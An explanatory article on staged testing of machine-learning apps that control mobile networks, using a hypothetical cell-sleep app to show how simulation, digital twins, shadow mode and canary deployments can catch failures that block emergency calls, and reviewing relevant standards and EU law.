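# Testing safety-critical AI in communication networks, from the laboratory to full deployment

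## What AI does in a network and why its failures matter

Communication networks carry calls for an ambulance over the same equipment as other calls, messages and data. Network operators have long used software to make routine decisions, such as which phone transmits next, which base station serves it and which cable route its data takes. Some of this software now relies on machine learning, where engineers train it on data instead of writing out its rules. A bad decision can cut people off from help, so operators have good reason to use staged testing, in which they test a system in settings progressively closer to live service and decide before each step whether it may proceed.

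### The parts of a network

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network (RAN), made up of base stations and their software, connects phones by radio to the core network. The core network identifies subscribers, sets up calls and passes data on to the internet. In the earliest mobile networks, a base station combined antennas with a radio unit and a baseband unit, the computer that converts between radio signals and data (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, 2026). Later designs moved much of the baseband work into software. For a long time, a single manufacturer supplied the hardware, the software and the link between them, which made it hard for an operator to replace any one piece.

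Each base station serves several sectors, like slices of a pie, and usually transmits on several frequencies in each. A cell is one frequency in one sector. Cells at the same site overlap. Low frequencies reach further and penetrate buildings better, but high frequencies usually carry more data. Operators need all these cells at busy hours but can do without some of them when demand is low.

The wide-area internet joins mobile cores, data centres and other networks over long distances. It consists of routers, which forward small packets of data, and the links between them. Two cities are usually connected by several paths, and software spreads the traffic across them so that no link overflows, and reroutes it when a link breaks. An emergency call can also depend on this, since the answering centre may be hundreds of kilometres from the caller.

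Independent suppliers can now sell programs that control base stations made by other companies. In 2018 five operators founded the O-RAN ALLIANCE, an industry body that specifies open interfaces between the parts of a radio access network (RAN). Earlier networks also adjusted themselves, as *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains, but the algorithm typically ran inside the equipment supplier's software, and the operator could do little more than set its targets. The O-RAN design adds two controllers that host network apps, called xApps and rApps. An xApp acts within about a second, using recent measurements from particular cells and phones, while an rApp acts more slowly, using the history of many cells. To balance load, for example, an rApp can draw up a policy from trends across a district, and an xApp can apply that policy when it chooses which cell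 should take over a particular phone.

### Control loops and their time limits

All these programs work in control loops, in which they take measurements, compute an action, send it to the equipment and measure again. One round of the slowest loop takes more than a million times as long as one round of the fastest.

| Control loop | Time for one round | Typical decision | Where the software runs |
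|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signal processing | Under a millisecond | How to recover data from a distorted signal | Base station |
| Scheduling | About a millisecond | Which phone uses which part of the spectrum next | Base station |
| Steering of users | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Which cell serves a phone | xApp, under a policy from an rApp |
| Energy saving | Minutes | Which cells may sleep | rApp, with faster rules in the base station |
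| Wide-area routing | Minutes | How to divide traffic among paths | Central controller |
| Fault repair | Minutes to hours | What broke and how to restore it | Operations centre |

A message from the base station to an outside controller and back can take longer than the time available for a scheduling decision, so scheduling stays in the base station. Researchers have proposed another kind of app, the dApp, that would also run there and act in under ten milliseconds. Fault repair is much slower, which gives engineers time to take part, and operators have begun to try language-model agents for it.

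Faster loops use finer data from a smaller area, while slower ones cover many cells at once. A loop's speed also affects how often rare errors occur and how long their effects last. Suppose one decision in a million is harmful. A scheduler that decides every millisecond would make a harmful decision about every 17 minutes in each cell. An rApp that sets each cell every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 decisions per cell in a year, so it would make a harmful one about every 28 years in a single cell, but nearly once a day across a network of 10,000 cells. The scheduler's mistake often delays data by a few milliseconds, because the phone sends the lost data again. A cell that the rApp wrongly puts to sleep may stay off until the next decision, 15 minutes later.

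Operators can also easily mistake the end of a loop for its success. A base station's acknowledgement shows only that a command arrived, and a later change in the measurements, such as a fall in a cell's load, shows only that something happened. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision software in network control, treats these as separate milestones and calls for a further check on the outcome, which here means whether people can still use the service.

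### What makes a function safety-critical

Engineers call a function safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone. The danger comes from what people use the network for, so few network functions look dangerous in themselves.

Emergency calls are the clearest example of why failures in a network matter. Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero, received 14.6 million calls in 2025, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026). That is about 40,000 a day, including misdials, and most came from mobile phones. Australian law makes carriers responsible for keeping their networks able to carry these calls at all times.

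Public-safety radio is the second use where network faults put people in physical danger. Police, fire and ambulance crews used to have their own radio systems, but in several countries they now rely partly on commercial mobile networks, often with priority over other users. The same schedulers and energy-saving rules then serve both the public and the crews, and a large incident can draw a crowd whose phones use up capacity in the cells the crews need.

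Sharing a controller among many base stations also makes its failures more serious. One controller for xApps usually covers tens of base stations, according to *dApps* (2025), and its decisions can affect up to thousands of phones, according to *Intelligence and Learning in O-RAN for Data-driven NextG Cellular Networks* (2020). An rApp can affect even more of the network. Neighbouring base stations normally back each other up, but they cannot do so if one controller sends all of them the same wrong instruction. Any shared component carries this risk, with or without AI. For example, a faulty time server disrupted Telstra's mobile network across Australia in July 2026, as IBTimes UK reported in *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'*.

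By this standard, an app is safety-critical if it controls something an emergency call depends on, even if it never handles the call itself.

### Three harms

Lost service means that a phone has no working connection through its own network, so calls, messages and data all stop at once. Customers notice within minutes, and a large loss shows in the operator's traffic figures. An emergency caller may still get through, because phones can use another operator's network for such calls if one covers the spot. But the phone has to recognise that its own network has gone. In an earlier Australian outage, some 3G towers stayed on the air without working service, which Parliament of Australia's *Committee views and recommendations* identifies as the reason emergency calls failed.

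Degraded service means that the phone stays connected but has slower data, poorer sound or longer waits. Researchers often use the word "outage" for this milder harm, so published figures need careful reading. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues, 2026) defines outage as the share of users who do not get the full data rate they asked for, and notes that these users are typically still connected. An outage of 13% in its simulation therefore does not mean that 13% of users lost their connection. Slow data rarely endangers anyone by itself, but severe congestion can, and the Department of Infrastructure lists it among the causes of failed emergency calls.

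The hardest harm to see is a failure of emergency access while ordinary service looks normal. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) describes one such failure, drawing on the independent review. On 18 September 2025, about three quarters of Triple Zero emergency calls from several Australian states failed for almost 14 hours on Optus's network, while the network automatically rerouted ordinary calls. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure.

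Emergency calls are such a small share of traffic that they barely affect averages. Australia has more than 30 million mobile phones, so even if every Triple Zero call came from one of them, each phone would make such a call about once in two years on average. A system can therefore score well on data rates and dropped calls in repeated tests and still have a failure mode, a specific way of going wrong, that blocks emergency calls in one valley. A test is unlikely to find this failure unless it counts emergency calls separately in each place.

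### Why learned software strains ordinary tests

A conformance test sends equipment a prescribed input and compares the response with the one required by a written specification. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's test centres work this way when, for example, they check that a radio unit from one supplier interoperates with a baseband unit from another. The method works only if someone can write down the right response and the software still behaves as it did when it passed.

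For many tasks given to AI in a network, nobody can specify the correct output in advance. When the software chooses which cells to put to sleep at night, for example, some choices are better than others, but the best one may become clear only afterwards. In *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) accept that occasional inaccuracies may occur, since the main goal is to improve the network's overall performance. Accepting occasional inaccuracies is reasonable for data rates but not for emergency calls.

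An AI system's outputs also vary. A trained model with fixed parameters will normally give the same output for the same input, but a live network hardly ever presents exactly the same input twice. Some controllers also use randomness to choose their actions. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built at Ericsson that draws random sequences of actions, predicts the result of each with a learned model of the network, keeps the best sequences and draws new ones close to them. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore end in different actions. Since passing one test is weak evidence, testers need to do many runs and state how often the result is acceptable.

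Training data affect a model's behaviour in ways that the program's code does not show. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, studied models that compress a phone's report on its radio channel so that the base station can reconstruct it. Models trained on data from one simulator failed on data from another that represents radio waves differently, and further training on the new data recovered most of the loss. Both simulators were respectable research tools, so a good score on either one is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a real street. Live data also contain few examples of the actions that safety tests most need to examine. Bouton and colleagues explain that operators avoid risky experiments on a working network, so their records include few unusual actions, and a model trained on them may learn little about what such actions would do.

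Traffic and user habits change, a process known as drift, so suppliers retrain and update their models. A test result applies only to the version tested, so my colleagues and I want operators to verify which version a base station is using after an update or a rollback. This is more than a clerical check when the model, its host and the radio equipment come from three different companies.

Models from different suppliers can also conflict. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues give the example of one xApp switching cells off to save energy while another switches them on to raise data rates. The network then oscillates, even though each xApp might pass its own tests. O-RAN currently gives apps no way to identify each other's goals, and suppliers often keep their models' inner workings secret, so the operator has to test the combination from outside.

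An engineer can read a faulty rule in conventional software, see which inputs trigger it and correct it, but cannot read a large trained model in the same way. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues left sophisticated AI out of their energy-saving app for this reason, to keep its operation fully explainable to operators. Conventional software does share some of AI's other problems. It also changes with every release, and its rules can also conflict. The Optus failure, for example, began with a firewall upgrade. Two of the three companies behind the report by Alavirad and colleagues, VIAVI and Keysight, also sell test equipment, so they gain if operators believe that they need new kinds of test.

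### An app that puts cells to sleep

A cell-sleep app is a small program that involves most of these difficulties. It tries to save energy by switching off lightly used cells and moving their users to others. At night, many cells serve almost no one. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) analyzed real 4G and 5G data and found that 64 of 195 5G cells could have been off for the entire week, saving 5.7 megawatt-hours.

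The usual design divides cells into coverage cells, which always stay on, and capacity cells, which may sleep. A capacity cell goes to sleep when its load falls below one threshold and wakes when the load on its coverage cell rises above another. Rules in the base station apply the thresholds within seconds, and an rApp can adjust them every 15 minutes or less often. In a learned version, such as the app in *ONDT* (2026), a model predicts from recent load whether a cell can stay off for the next period without harming its users. That app was tested in a digital twin, a model of a network that runs alongside measurements from the real one. It saved about 35% of the energy, but the share of users below their target data rate rose by three to four percentage points.

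Those figures describe degraded service, which an operator may well accept in exchange for the energy savings. The danger to a caller is losing coverage altogether. *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) describes a rule that puts a cell to sleep if it had no connected phones during the last monitoring period, unless the cell woke only recently. For a cell with light traffic, the rule first checks that every phone it serves can receive a neighbouring cell well enough. Both conditions consider only connected phones, so the rule could switch off the only cell that an idle phone can reach.

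Suppose the house is behind a hill, where only the sleeping cell can reach it, and its owner wakes at three in the morning with chest pain and calls for help. If another operator covers the house, that operator's network can carry the call. Otherwise the phone has nothing to connect to. The cell stays asleep because a phone that cannot reach the coverage cell adds no load to it, and so never triggers the wake-up threshold. The always-on coverage cells should prevent this, provided that the operator's coverage map is right about the house and the coverage cell is working that night. If either assumption fails, the operator's performance figures may not show the problem, since a phone without a cell reports no data rate.

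## The stages of testing and the conditions for moving on

An operator has several chances to find a coverage gap, such as the house behind the hill, before someone there needs to call an ambulance. The supplier can check the app's code and run the app on a simulated network. The operator can then try it on a model of its own network, let it make decisions that nobody carries out, and finally give it control of a few cells. In staged testing, the app must pass a gate, which is a set of written conditions, before each of these steps.

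Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes six gates for network software that learns by trial and error: unit tests, simulator tests, digital-twin tests, shadow mode, a limited canary and monitored deployment. In shadow mode the app runs on live data but has no control. A canary is a small part of the live network that receives a change first. Bista recommends safety metrics and criteria for going back at every gate. This is a textbook author's advice, not an experimental finding, but several of the steps also appear under other names in mobile network standards.

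A second list later in the same book begins with recorded scenarios that the model did not see in training. It also requires the operator to test its monitoring and its rollback (the return to the old software) before full deployment. That condition is worth adopting, because an operator that skips these tests may discover during an outage that the old version no longer installs.

### What happens at each stage

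Component tests check the parts of an app separately. The supplier runs them because it usually has the only copy of the code. Before testing starts, someone has to write down what the app controls, what it can measure and what it must never do. Bista's tests cover the permitted range of each action, the scaling of measurements and the reward, which is the score the model learns to increase. A reward with the wrong sign would train the app to do the opposite of what its designers want.

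Two quick comparisons help find such errors. If random decisions already do nearly as well as possible, the test environment is probably too easy, or the reward reveals information that the app should not have. If an engineer's sensible rule does worse than random decisions, the fault is probably in the reward or in the step that turns the model's output into commands. An app should pass every component test before moving on, because these faults are easy to fix at this stage.

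Simulation lets the supplier try many situations, including ones that would be dangerous on a live network, and an independent laboratory can repeat the work. Bista asks for several traffic patterns, equipment failures and random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices so that others can repeat a run. One worked plan in the book, for a controller that routes traffic and steers a drone, uses ten seeds and six kinds of scenario, including a traffic burst, a weakened link and late measurements. The plan also compares the new controller with the rule-based one it would replace, since beating only random choices and a weak neural network would not be convincing.

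The choice of metric can determine which policy passes a test. Bista gives an invented example of two policies for dividing traffic between a cheap link and a reliable one. Policy A carries 115 megabits per second on average, and policy B carries 98. But the slowest 5% of urgent packets take more than 9.8 milliseconds under policy A, compared with 5.4 under policy B. Only policy B meets the book's limit of 6 milliseconds for urgent traffic. A gate that required only high average throughput would let policy A through despite its delays.

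A digital twin test replays the operator's own records, so the operator has to run it or share those records. The twin itself must qualify first. Bista measures its error by comparing predictions with measurements over time:

L = Σₜ ‖W(mₜ − m̂ₜ)‖²

Here mₜ is the set of measurements at time t, m̂ₜ is the twin's prediction of them, and W gives more weight to the quantities that matter for safety. If L is large, engineers must repair the twin before using it to judge the app. If L is small and the app still does badly, they send the app back to simulation or retraining.

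A small L means little if the measurements leave out emergency access. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys work from 2000 to early 2026 on predicting network performance. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, sorts performance measures into availability, accessibility, retainability, mobility and integrity. Every measure in the survey falls under integrity, the quality of a service people are already using, and none falls under accessibility, which is whether they can get the service at all. An operator that builds its twin from these methods may therefore predict speed and delay very well but have no estimate of whether a phone can place a call.

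In shadow mode the existing controller keeps control while the operator records what the new app would have done. Bista's test subtracts the predicted cost of the existing controller's action from the predicted cost of the app's action in the same situation:

Δₜ = Ĉ(sₜ, app's action) − Ĉ(sₜ, existing controller's action)

The state of the network is sₜ, and Ĉ is a model that predicts harm, such as delays that exceed their limits. A positive Δ means that the app looks riskier. In one place Bista would continue testing until this score is stable across traffic patterns, link failures and users' movements, but the worked plan requires only 48 hours of replay with the score below a threshold. Two days cannot cover a whole week and are unlikely to include a storm or a broken link, so the broader condition is better for anything that affects emergency calls.

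There is some evidence that shadow mode finds faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a body such as a robot. In an average run, tests in an isolated sandbox revealed 24 cases of drift from policy, 18 stalls and 6 cases of poorer recovery from faults. Shadow mode revealed 17 more cases of policy drift, along with 8 cases of unstable retrying, a fault that appeared under live timing and that the sandbox had not revealed at all. These counts are weak evidence about base stations, but an xApp that resends a command whenever an acknowledgement is late could have the same kind of fault, and a simulator in which acknowledgements always arrive on time would hide it.

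The canary is the first stage at which the app can hurt someone. Before it begins, the operator needs a working rollback and a named person who may order it at any hour. The operator should also record both what the app proposed and what the network carried out, because a guardrail may have changed the decision. In Bista's example, an app divides 100 blocks of spectrum and offers 15 to urgent traffic. Urgent packets are already too slow, so the guardrail raises the share to 30. If this happens often, good canary results are much stronger evidence that the guardrail works than that the model does.

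The monitored deployment stage has no exit condition. The operator watches for drift, keeps alarms and a fallback controller ready, and lets staff override the app. Drift can come from users, new equipment software, or a change in the operator's own rules.

A reasonable rule is that a failed app returns to the earliest stage whose result no longer holds. A retrained model starts again with component tests, many of which can run automatically. If a new tower block is built, the code tests remain valid but the digital twin does not. Alavirad and colleagues likewise allow a return to an earlier stage from any point. In their worked example, the model's accuracy kept rising on its training data but not on the data held back for validation. This is a sign that the model was memorising examples, and engineers can see it before running any simulator.

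A supplier that keeps retraining its app until it passes a gate's fixed set of scenarios has partly fitted the app to the test, so the operator should keep some scenarios back and replace those the supplier has seen. This matters more as tools get faster, because each new attempt takes less time. NAOMI, a system for managing machine learning in networks, deployed models up to 40% faster than an open framework used for comparison, according to *An Overview and Solution for Democratizing AI Workflows at the Network Edge* (2024).

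### The cell-sleep app at each gate

The table below applies the six stages to the cell-sleep app. No standard sets the numbers in the table, which are examples of conditions that two people could check and agree on.

| Stage | Who runs it | Condition for moving on | What sends the app back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Supplier | In 100,000 generated inputs, some with missing or old measurements, the app never tries to switch off a coverage cell | Any such command: correct the code |
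| Simulation | Supplier, then an independent laboratory | In 10 runs of each of 20 scenarios, the app uses at least 10% less energy than the present rule, and no phone, connected or idle, loses its last usable cell | A phone without a cell, or a saving that disappears in some runs: retrain or redesign |
| Digital twin | Operator | The twin predicts each cell's load to within 10%, and every mapped address keeps a usable cell throughout a 28-day replay | Poor predictions: repair the twin. An address without a cell: change the app |
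| Shadow mode | Operator | In 28 days, the app never proposes to switch off a cell that served a phone with no other usable cell at any time in those 28 days | One such proposal: correct the coverage map and repeat the twin test |
| Canary | Operator | With 20 cells under the app's control for 14 nights, all 200 test calls from places with weak signal connect, and staff can wake every cell within two minutes | A failed call or a slow wake-up: restore the old rule at once, then find the stage that should have caught the fault |
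| Monitored deployment | Operator | None; staff count failed emergency calls separately for each cell | A failed call near a sleeping cell, a new model version or a change in coverage |

The problem with the house behind the hill would easily go undetected at the first three gates. Component tests find nothing because the code does what its designers intended. The simulator includes the house only if someone thought to model such a hill. The digital twin relies on the operator's coverage map, which is wrong in this case.

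Shadow mode offers the first good chance to find the house, because the capacity cell stays on and the owner's phone keeps using it. When the phone is active, the network can have it report which neighbouring cells it receives, and here it receives none. But the app proposes to switch the cell off at three in the morning, when the owner is probably asleep, so a test that compared each proposal only with the phones active at that moment would miss the house. The condition in the table therefore covers all 28 days. At one decision every 15 minutes, that gives 2,688 proposals for each cell.

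The canary condition requires test calls because real emergency calls are too rare. Suppose the 20 cells serve 1,000 phones. At the Australian rate of about one emergency call per phone every two years, those phones would make about 19 calls in two weeks, and most would come when the cells were awake. An operator that waited for complaints could finish the canary without any relevant calls. Staff therefore have to make the test calls from the weak spots, by arrangement with the answering centre.

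The energy condition stops an app from passing by doing nothing, since an app that never puts a cell to sleep meets every safety condition in the table.

### The life cycles in the standards

The European standards body ETSI publishes 3GPP's specification for managing AI as *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025). It has five steps: training, testing, emulation, deployment and inference (running the trained model on new data). 3GPP's earlier *AI/ML management* has four phases and includes testing in the training phase.

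Testing in this specification is narrower than in Bista's ladder. It means running the model on data not used to train or validate it, and scoring the output. The specification lists the usual machine-learning scores, such as accuracy, precision and mean squared error. For the cell-sleep app, these would measure how well the model predicts the load on a cell, but not what happens to callers once the cell is off.

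Emulation addresses that question by running the model in an artificial environment before it reaches the real network. The environment could be what this reference calls a simulator, an emulator or a digital twin. A model fails if it misses its target or harms other functions in the network, and it is then retrained. ETSI warns in the same specification that applying a model to the production network straight after training or testing may harm the network, because the two environments differ. Emulation is still optional, so a supplier may skip it and comply.

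An operator can build shadow mode and a canary from functions that the specification describes, although the five steps include neither. To run a model in shadow mode, the operator can switch it on, collect its output without acting on it, and compare that output with later measurements. For a canary, the operator can load one model at several sites and activate each copy separately. During live use, the operator can restrict the range of the model's outputs, set how often to evaluate performance, and deactivate or replace a model that gets worse.

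The specification also covers testing a group of models together, but the same training function produces all the models in the group, and they are meant to cooperate. The group would not normally include apps from rival suppliers, such as the pair that switched the same cells off and on.

According to *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a set of notes on the O-RAN ALLIANCE's workflow, a model always receives some training offline, away from the live network, even if it learns by trial and error. Engineers must also train and test it before deployment, which keeps an untrained app's first mistakes from affecting real callers. The workflow allows later learning in the live network, but this complicates staged testing because each update changes the model that passed the gates. 3GPP also allows online learning and recommends that operators be able to limit the settings a model may try.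 For an app that can affect emergency calls, it is safer to freeze the model while it is in service and send each retrained version through the gates.

3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network, which School of Specs reproduces as *38.300v19.3.0*, sets the same minimum: engineers need to train, validate and test a model before deployment. It also states that base stations do not exchange information about their models' performance over the network's standard interfaces. An operator with equipment from two suppliers therefore needs another way to get both sets of test results, most simply a clause in each contract.

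### Who decides

The supplier, the operator or an independent laboratory can run tests, but each has limitations. The supplier knows the model but has little data from the area the operator serves. The operator has that data and the live network but often cannot see inside the model. An independent laboratory has no product to sell and can compare several suppliers on the same equipment, but it usually has neither the code nor the live network. Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, lets a laboratory work without the supplier's confidential information, but it limits what the laboratory can explain when an app fails.

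ETSI divides the work between a producer, which provides a service such as training or testing, and a consumer, usually the operator. The consumer can request a test, choose the scores and set the pass mark. The producer, which may be the company that trained the model, can also start tests itself, retrain the model if the result is poor, and load a new version without a specific request. In that case the operator sets a policy beforehand, which might include a minimum test score and the hours when the producer may load new versions. The operator then approves only the policy, not each model. That may be acceptable for software that compresses radio measurements. For the cell-sleep app, a person should approve each version. Bista similarly reserves high-impact changes for a human operator.

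A supplier that tests its own product has good reasons to want it to pass. Payment may depend on acceptance, a failed gate delays the launch, and the engineers who built the app believe in it. The supplier's choices of scenarios, number of runs and comparison rule can each favour the app a little without anyone falsifying anything. For example, reporting only the best of ten random runs is enough to make an unreliable app look good.

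Separating the roles partly removes this incentive. The operator can write the conditions before it sees any results, keep the test scenarios to itself and require records of every run, including failed ones. The specification also lets the operator cap the number of test iterations, which limits a supplier's retries. The person who signs off should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date. An independent laboratory helps most at the simulation stage, where it can repeat the supplier's runs, but if it depends on suppliers for its income, it has a weaker form of the same incentive.

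The operator also has a conflict of interest, because it keeps the money that the sleeping cells save, while most of the harm from a failed emergency call falls on the caller. If the operator takes over all testing from its supplier, the conflict only moves from one company to the other. Within the operator, the team responsible for emergency calls should be able to stop the cell-sleep app, and the team with the energy budget should not be able to overrule that decision.

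### What is compulsory and what is advice

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A testing service shall let the operator request a test, set a policy for it and receive the results. An emulation service should let the operator choose an environment and receive a report. These provisions concern the functions that a product offers, so a supplier can provide all of them to an operator that never runs a test. The specification does not set a pass mark, which the supplier and operator must agree between themselves.

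Neither Bista's ladder nor the report by Alavirad and colleagues is binding, and the report carries a notice that it does not represent the O-RAN ALLIANCE's view. Operators have also written guidance for themselves. *MLOPs for highly autonomous networks* (2025), from the mobile operators' association NGMN, recommends processes for developing and running machine learning in networks. Its contributors include the operators China Mobile, BT and UScellular, as well as the equipment vendor Huawei.

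In the United States, advisory groups to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, looked at AI in network control in 2021 and at AI in commercial and public-safety networks in 2025 and 2026. These groups can recommend tests, but only the FCC can turn a recommendation into a rule.

Some laws already penalise operators for failures caused by poor testing. Australian carriers, for example, have a duty to keep emergency calls working, which gives them a reason to test, but regulators usually find breaches of such a duty after calls have failed.

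The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communication networks. The provider, normally the company that develops the system, must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them before it goes on the market or into service. This is close to the definition of a gate, although the Act sets no thresholds of its own.

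It is less clear which network apps the Act covers. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, which could include the cell-sleep app. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. The cell-sleep app saves energy and does not protect anyone, so a learned guardrail that stops it from switching off a caller's last cell fits this description much better. On that reading, the law would require more testing of the guardrail than of the app whose errors it guards against.

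Under the Act, providers of AI for critical infrastructure carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside body. An operator that wants independent tests will therefore have to ask for them in its contracts. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, even if the system continues to learn in service.

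The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Under the 2024 text, a system already in service when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A cell-sleep app installed in the summer of 2027 could therefore run for years outside the testing rules if regulators don't regard retraining as a significant design change.

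## Laboratory tests: datasets, simulators, emulators and digital twins

The first three gates for the cell-sleep app rely on laboratory tests, in which a model replaces part of the network. Such a test gives misleading results if the model leaves out something that matters. For example, a simulated town without hills would give the wrong picture of coverage at the house behind the hill. Interpreting any laboratory result therefore starts with establishing which parts of the test were real.

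### What is real and what is modelled

| Method | Real | Modelled or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The trained model, and sometimes the measurements | Any response of the network to the model's decisions |
| Simulator | The trained model | The network's software, radio signals, users and clock |
| Emulator | The trained model, the network's software and the clock | The links or radio channels, and the users |
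| Hardware in the loop | The software, the clock, and equipment such as a base station or a phone's modem | The space between the devices, and the users |
| Digital twin | Recent measurements from one particular network | Everything else, through a simulator or an emulator |

Testing a model on held-out data, which were not used to train it, requires the fewest resources. Even if the data are real measurements, they were recorded earlier, so a bad decision by the model has no consequences.

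A simulator computes how the network would respond, often faster than real time, which makes it attractive for training. *Emulation vs Simulation* (2026) studies how senders on satellite links decide how fast to transmit, which is known as congestion control. It points out that simulated time stops while a learned model computes its answer, so a large, slow model's delay does not affect its results. On real equipment, its decisions would arrive late and be based on outdated conditions. An xApp that needed two seconds for each decision could do well in a simulator and be useless in a control loop that allows only one.

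An emulator avoids this problem because it runs real programs on a real clock. Mahimahi, an emulator for internet links, replays a recording of when a link could deliver packets, while unmodified programs send data through it. The recording stays the same whatever the program does, but a real base station may give a phone more capacity when more data is waiting, so a replay can be wrong for a program that sends in a new pattern.

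Mininet, another emulator, builds a network of virtual switches and links on ordinary computers. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) uses it to compare learned and hand-written rules because published prototypes can run on it unchanged and other researchers can repeat the experiments. Earlier work by the same team found that Aurora, another learned method, performs poorly in real-world settings, particularly when several connections compete. A test with one sender at a time could easily miss that weakness.

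Colosseum runs complete 5G and O-RAN software and passes the signals through hardware that imitates radio channels. *ONDT* classes it as a digital twin, although it also fits the definitions of an emulator and of hardware in the loop. Because these terms overlap so much, an operator should ask a supplier which parts of a test were real rather than rely on the platform's label.

A digital twin can be too slow for a long test. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin built on a simulator that models individual packets. With four cells and six phones, it needed about 123 seconds to compute eight seconds of network time. At that rate, the 28-day replay in the cell-sleep app's third gate would take more than a year. A coarser twin that computed only the signal at each address and the load on each cell every 15 minutes could finish in time. It would be suitable for checking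 who loses coverage, but it would not show late or lost commands.

### A worked example from 2024

Alavirad and colleagues ran a series of laboratory tests on a public model for beam selection. The model is old, but its faults are easy to follow. At very high frequencies, a base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams, so the transmitter and the receiver must each choose a direction. The model receives a simplified map of a street, with the positions and sizes of the vehicles, and picks the best pair of beams for one of them. With 16 antenna elements at each end, 256 pairs are possible in theory, but only 61 occur as answers in the data.

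The data were simulated. One program moved vehicles along a street of concrete buildings. Another found the strongest beams using ray tracing, which calculates how radio waves travel and bounce in a three-dimensional scene.

The first fault was class imbalance, meaning that some answers were much more common than others. One pair of beams was correct in more than half of the samples, so a program that always chose it would be right more than half the time without learning anything. Data for the cell-sleep app could have the same fault. If sleeping is harmless in 99% of the records, an app that always puts the cell to sleep is 99% accurate, even though it is wrong in every case where sleeping causes harm.

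The receivers also lay mostly along one diagonal of the map, although the model was meant to work across the whole square. Engineers call this spatial bias. The held-out samples followed the same diagonal, so a good score on them did not show how well the model worked in the two empty corners. The model was also overfitted, since its score rose only on its training examples.

In an adversarial test, the team added calculated noise to the inputs. Accuracy fell considerably, and the model mistook beam class 11 for class 19 almost 400 times. This shows that small changes to the inputs can make the model fail, but not how often such changes would occur in a street. Deliberately searching for bad inputs requires separate methods. In a further analysis of one decision, the diagonal of the map again had the most influence, which is consistent with the spatial bias.

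The last test flipped each map horizontally, which moved the receivers into the corners that the training data had missed. Nobody had calculated the correct beams for these new maps, so the team could not score the answers. It measured the model's uncertainty instead, using entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to beam pair i. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one pair and highest when it divides the probability equally among all 61. The entropy values were spread differently on the flipped maps than on the originals, which suggested that training had not prepared the model for receivers in those places.

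Entropy is a useful warning sign because it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so an operator could also use it in a live network. But a model can be confident and wrong, so low entropy doesn't prove that it is safe. Running the ray tracer again with vehicles in the empty corners would have been a better test because it would have provided the correct answers.

### Four ways to test a model in a new place

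3GPP's technical report TR 38.843 covers AI for the radio link between phones and base stations. It defines four tests of generalisation, the ability to work on data unlike the training data. Gao and colleagues summarise the tests as follows, where A and B are two datasets, perhaps from two cities.

| Case | Training | Testing | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of A | The rest of A | The model works on more data of the same kind |
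| 2 | A | B | The model works in a new setting without changes |
| 3 | A, then further training (fine-tuning) on part of B | The rest of B | The model can adapt, given data from the new setting |
| 4 | A mixed with part of B | The rest of B | Joint training prepares the model for B |

Most published studies use only Case 1. If engineers divide the samples at random, many test points will lie close to training points, perhaps on the same pavement with the same building blocking the signal. A model can then score highly because it was trained on data from the same street. A Case 1 test does not show how the model would perform in a new city, where street widths, building materials, antenna heights and the times when people move around are different.

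Gao and colleagues showed how large the effect can be for compressed channel reports. They measured the error that remains after the base station rebuilds the report, as a share of the original signal's power. Their best model on the indoor data, trained on a simulated conference room, had an error of about 0.03% in that room. The error rose to 13% on a simulated street from the same software and to 27% in a simulated factory from different software. Further training reduced the error to about 0.03% on the street and 0.09% in the factory.

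That recovery took about 50,000 training examples from each new setting, which an operator may not have when it enters a new city. The direction of the move also mattered. When trained on the factory data, the same design had an error of only about 0.25% in the conference room without further training, perhaps because a factory full of metal produces more varied reflections. All four settings were simulated.

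Getting better data is hard. 3GPP specifies settings for generating datasets but does not supply a standard dataset, and encourages companies to use simulation. According to Gao and colleagues, datasets based on ray tracing cannot represent changes over time, while statistical ones may simplify the hardware and surroundings. Some measured datasets contain no outdoor data, and others contain no indoor data.

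For the cell-sleep app, the operator can make the held-out test much more demanding with little extra work by holding out whole districts and months instead of random samples. The score will probably fall, but it will better reflect how the app performs in places and periods it wasn't trained on.

### Measured differences from real networks

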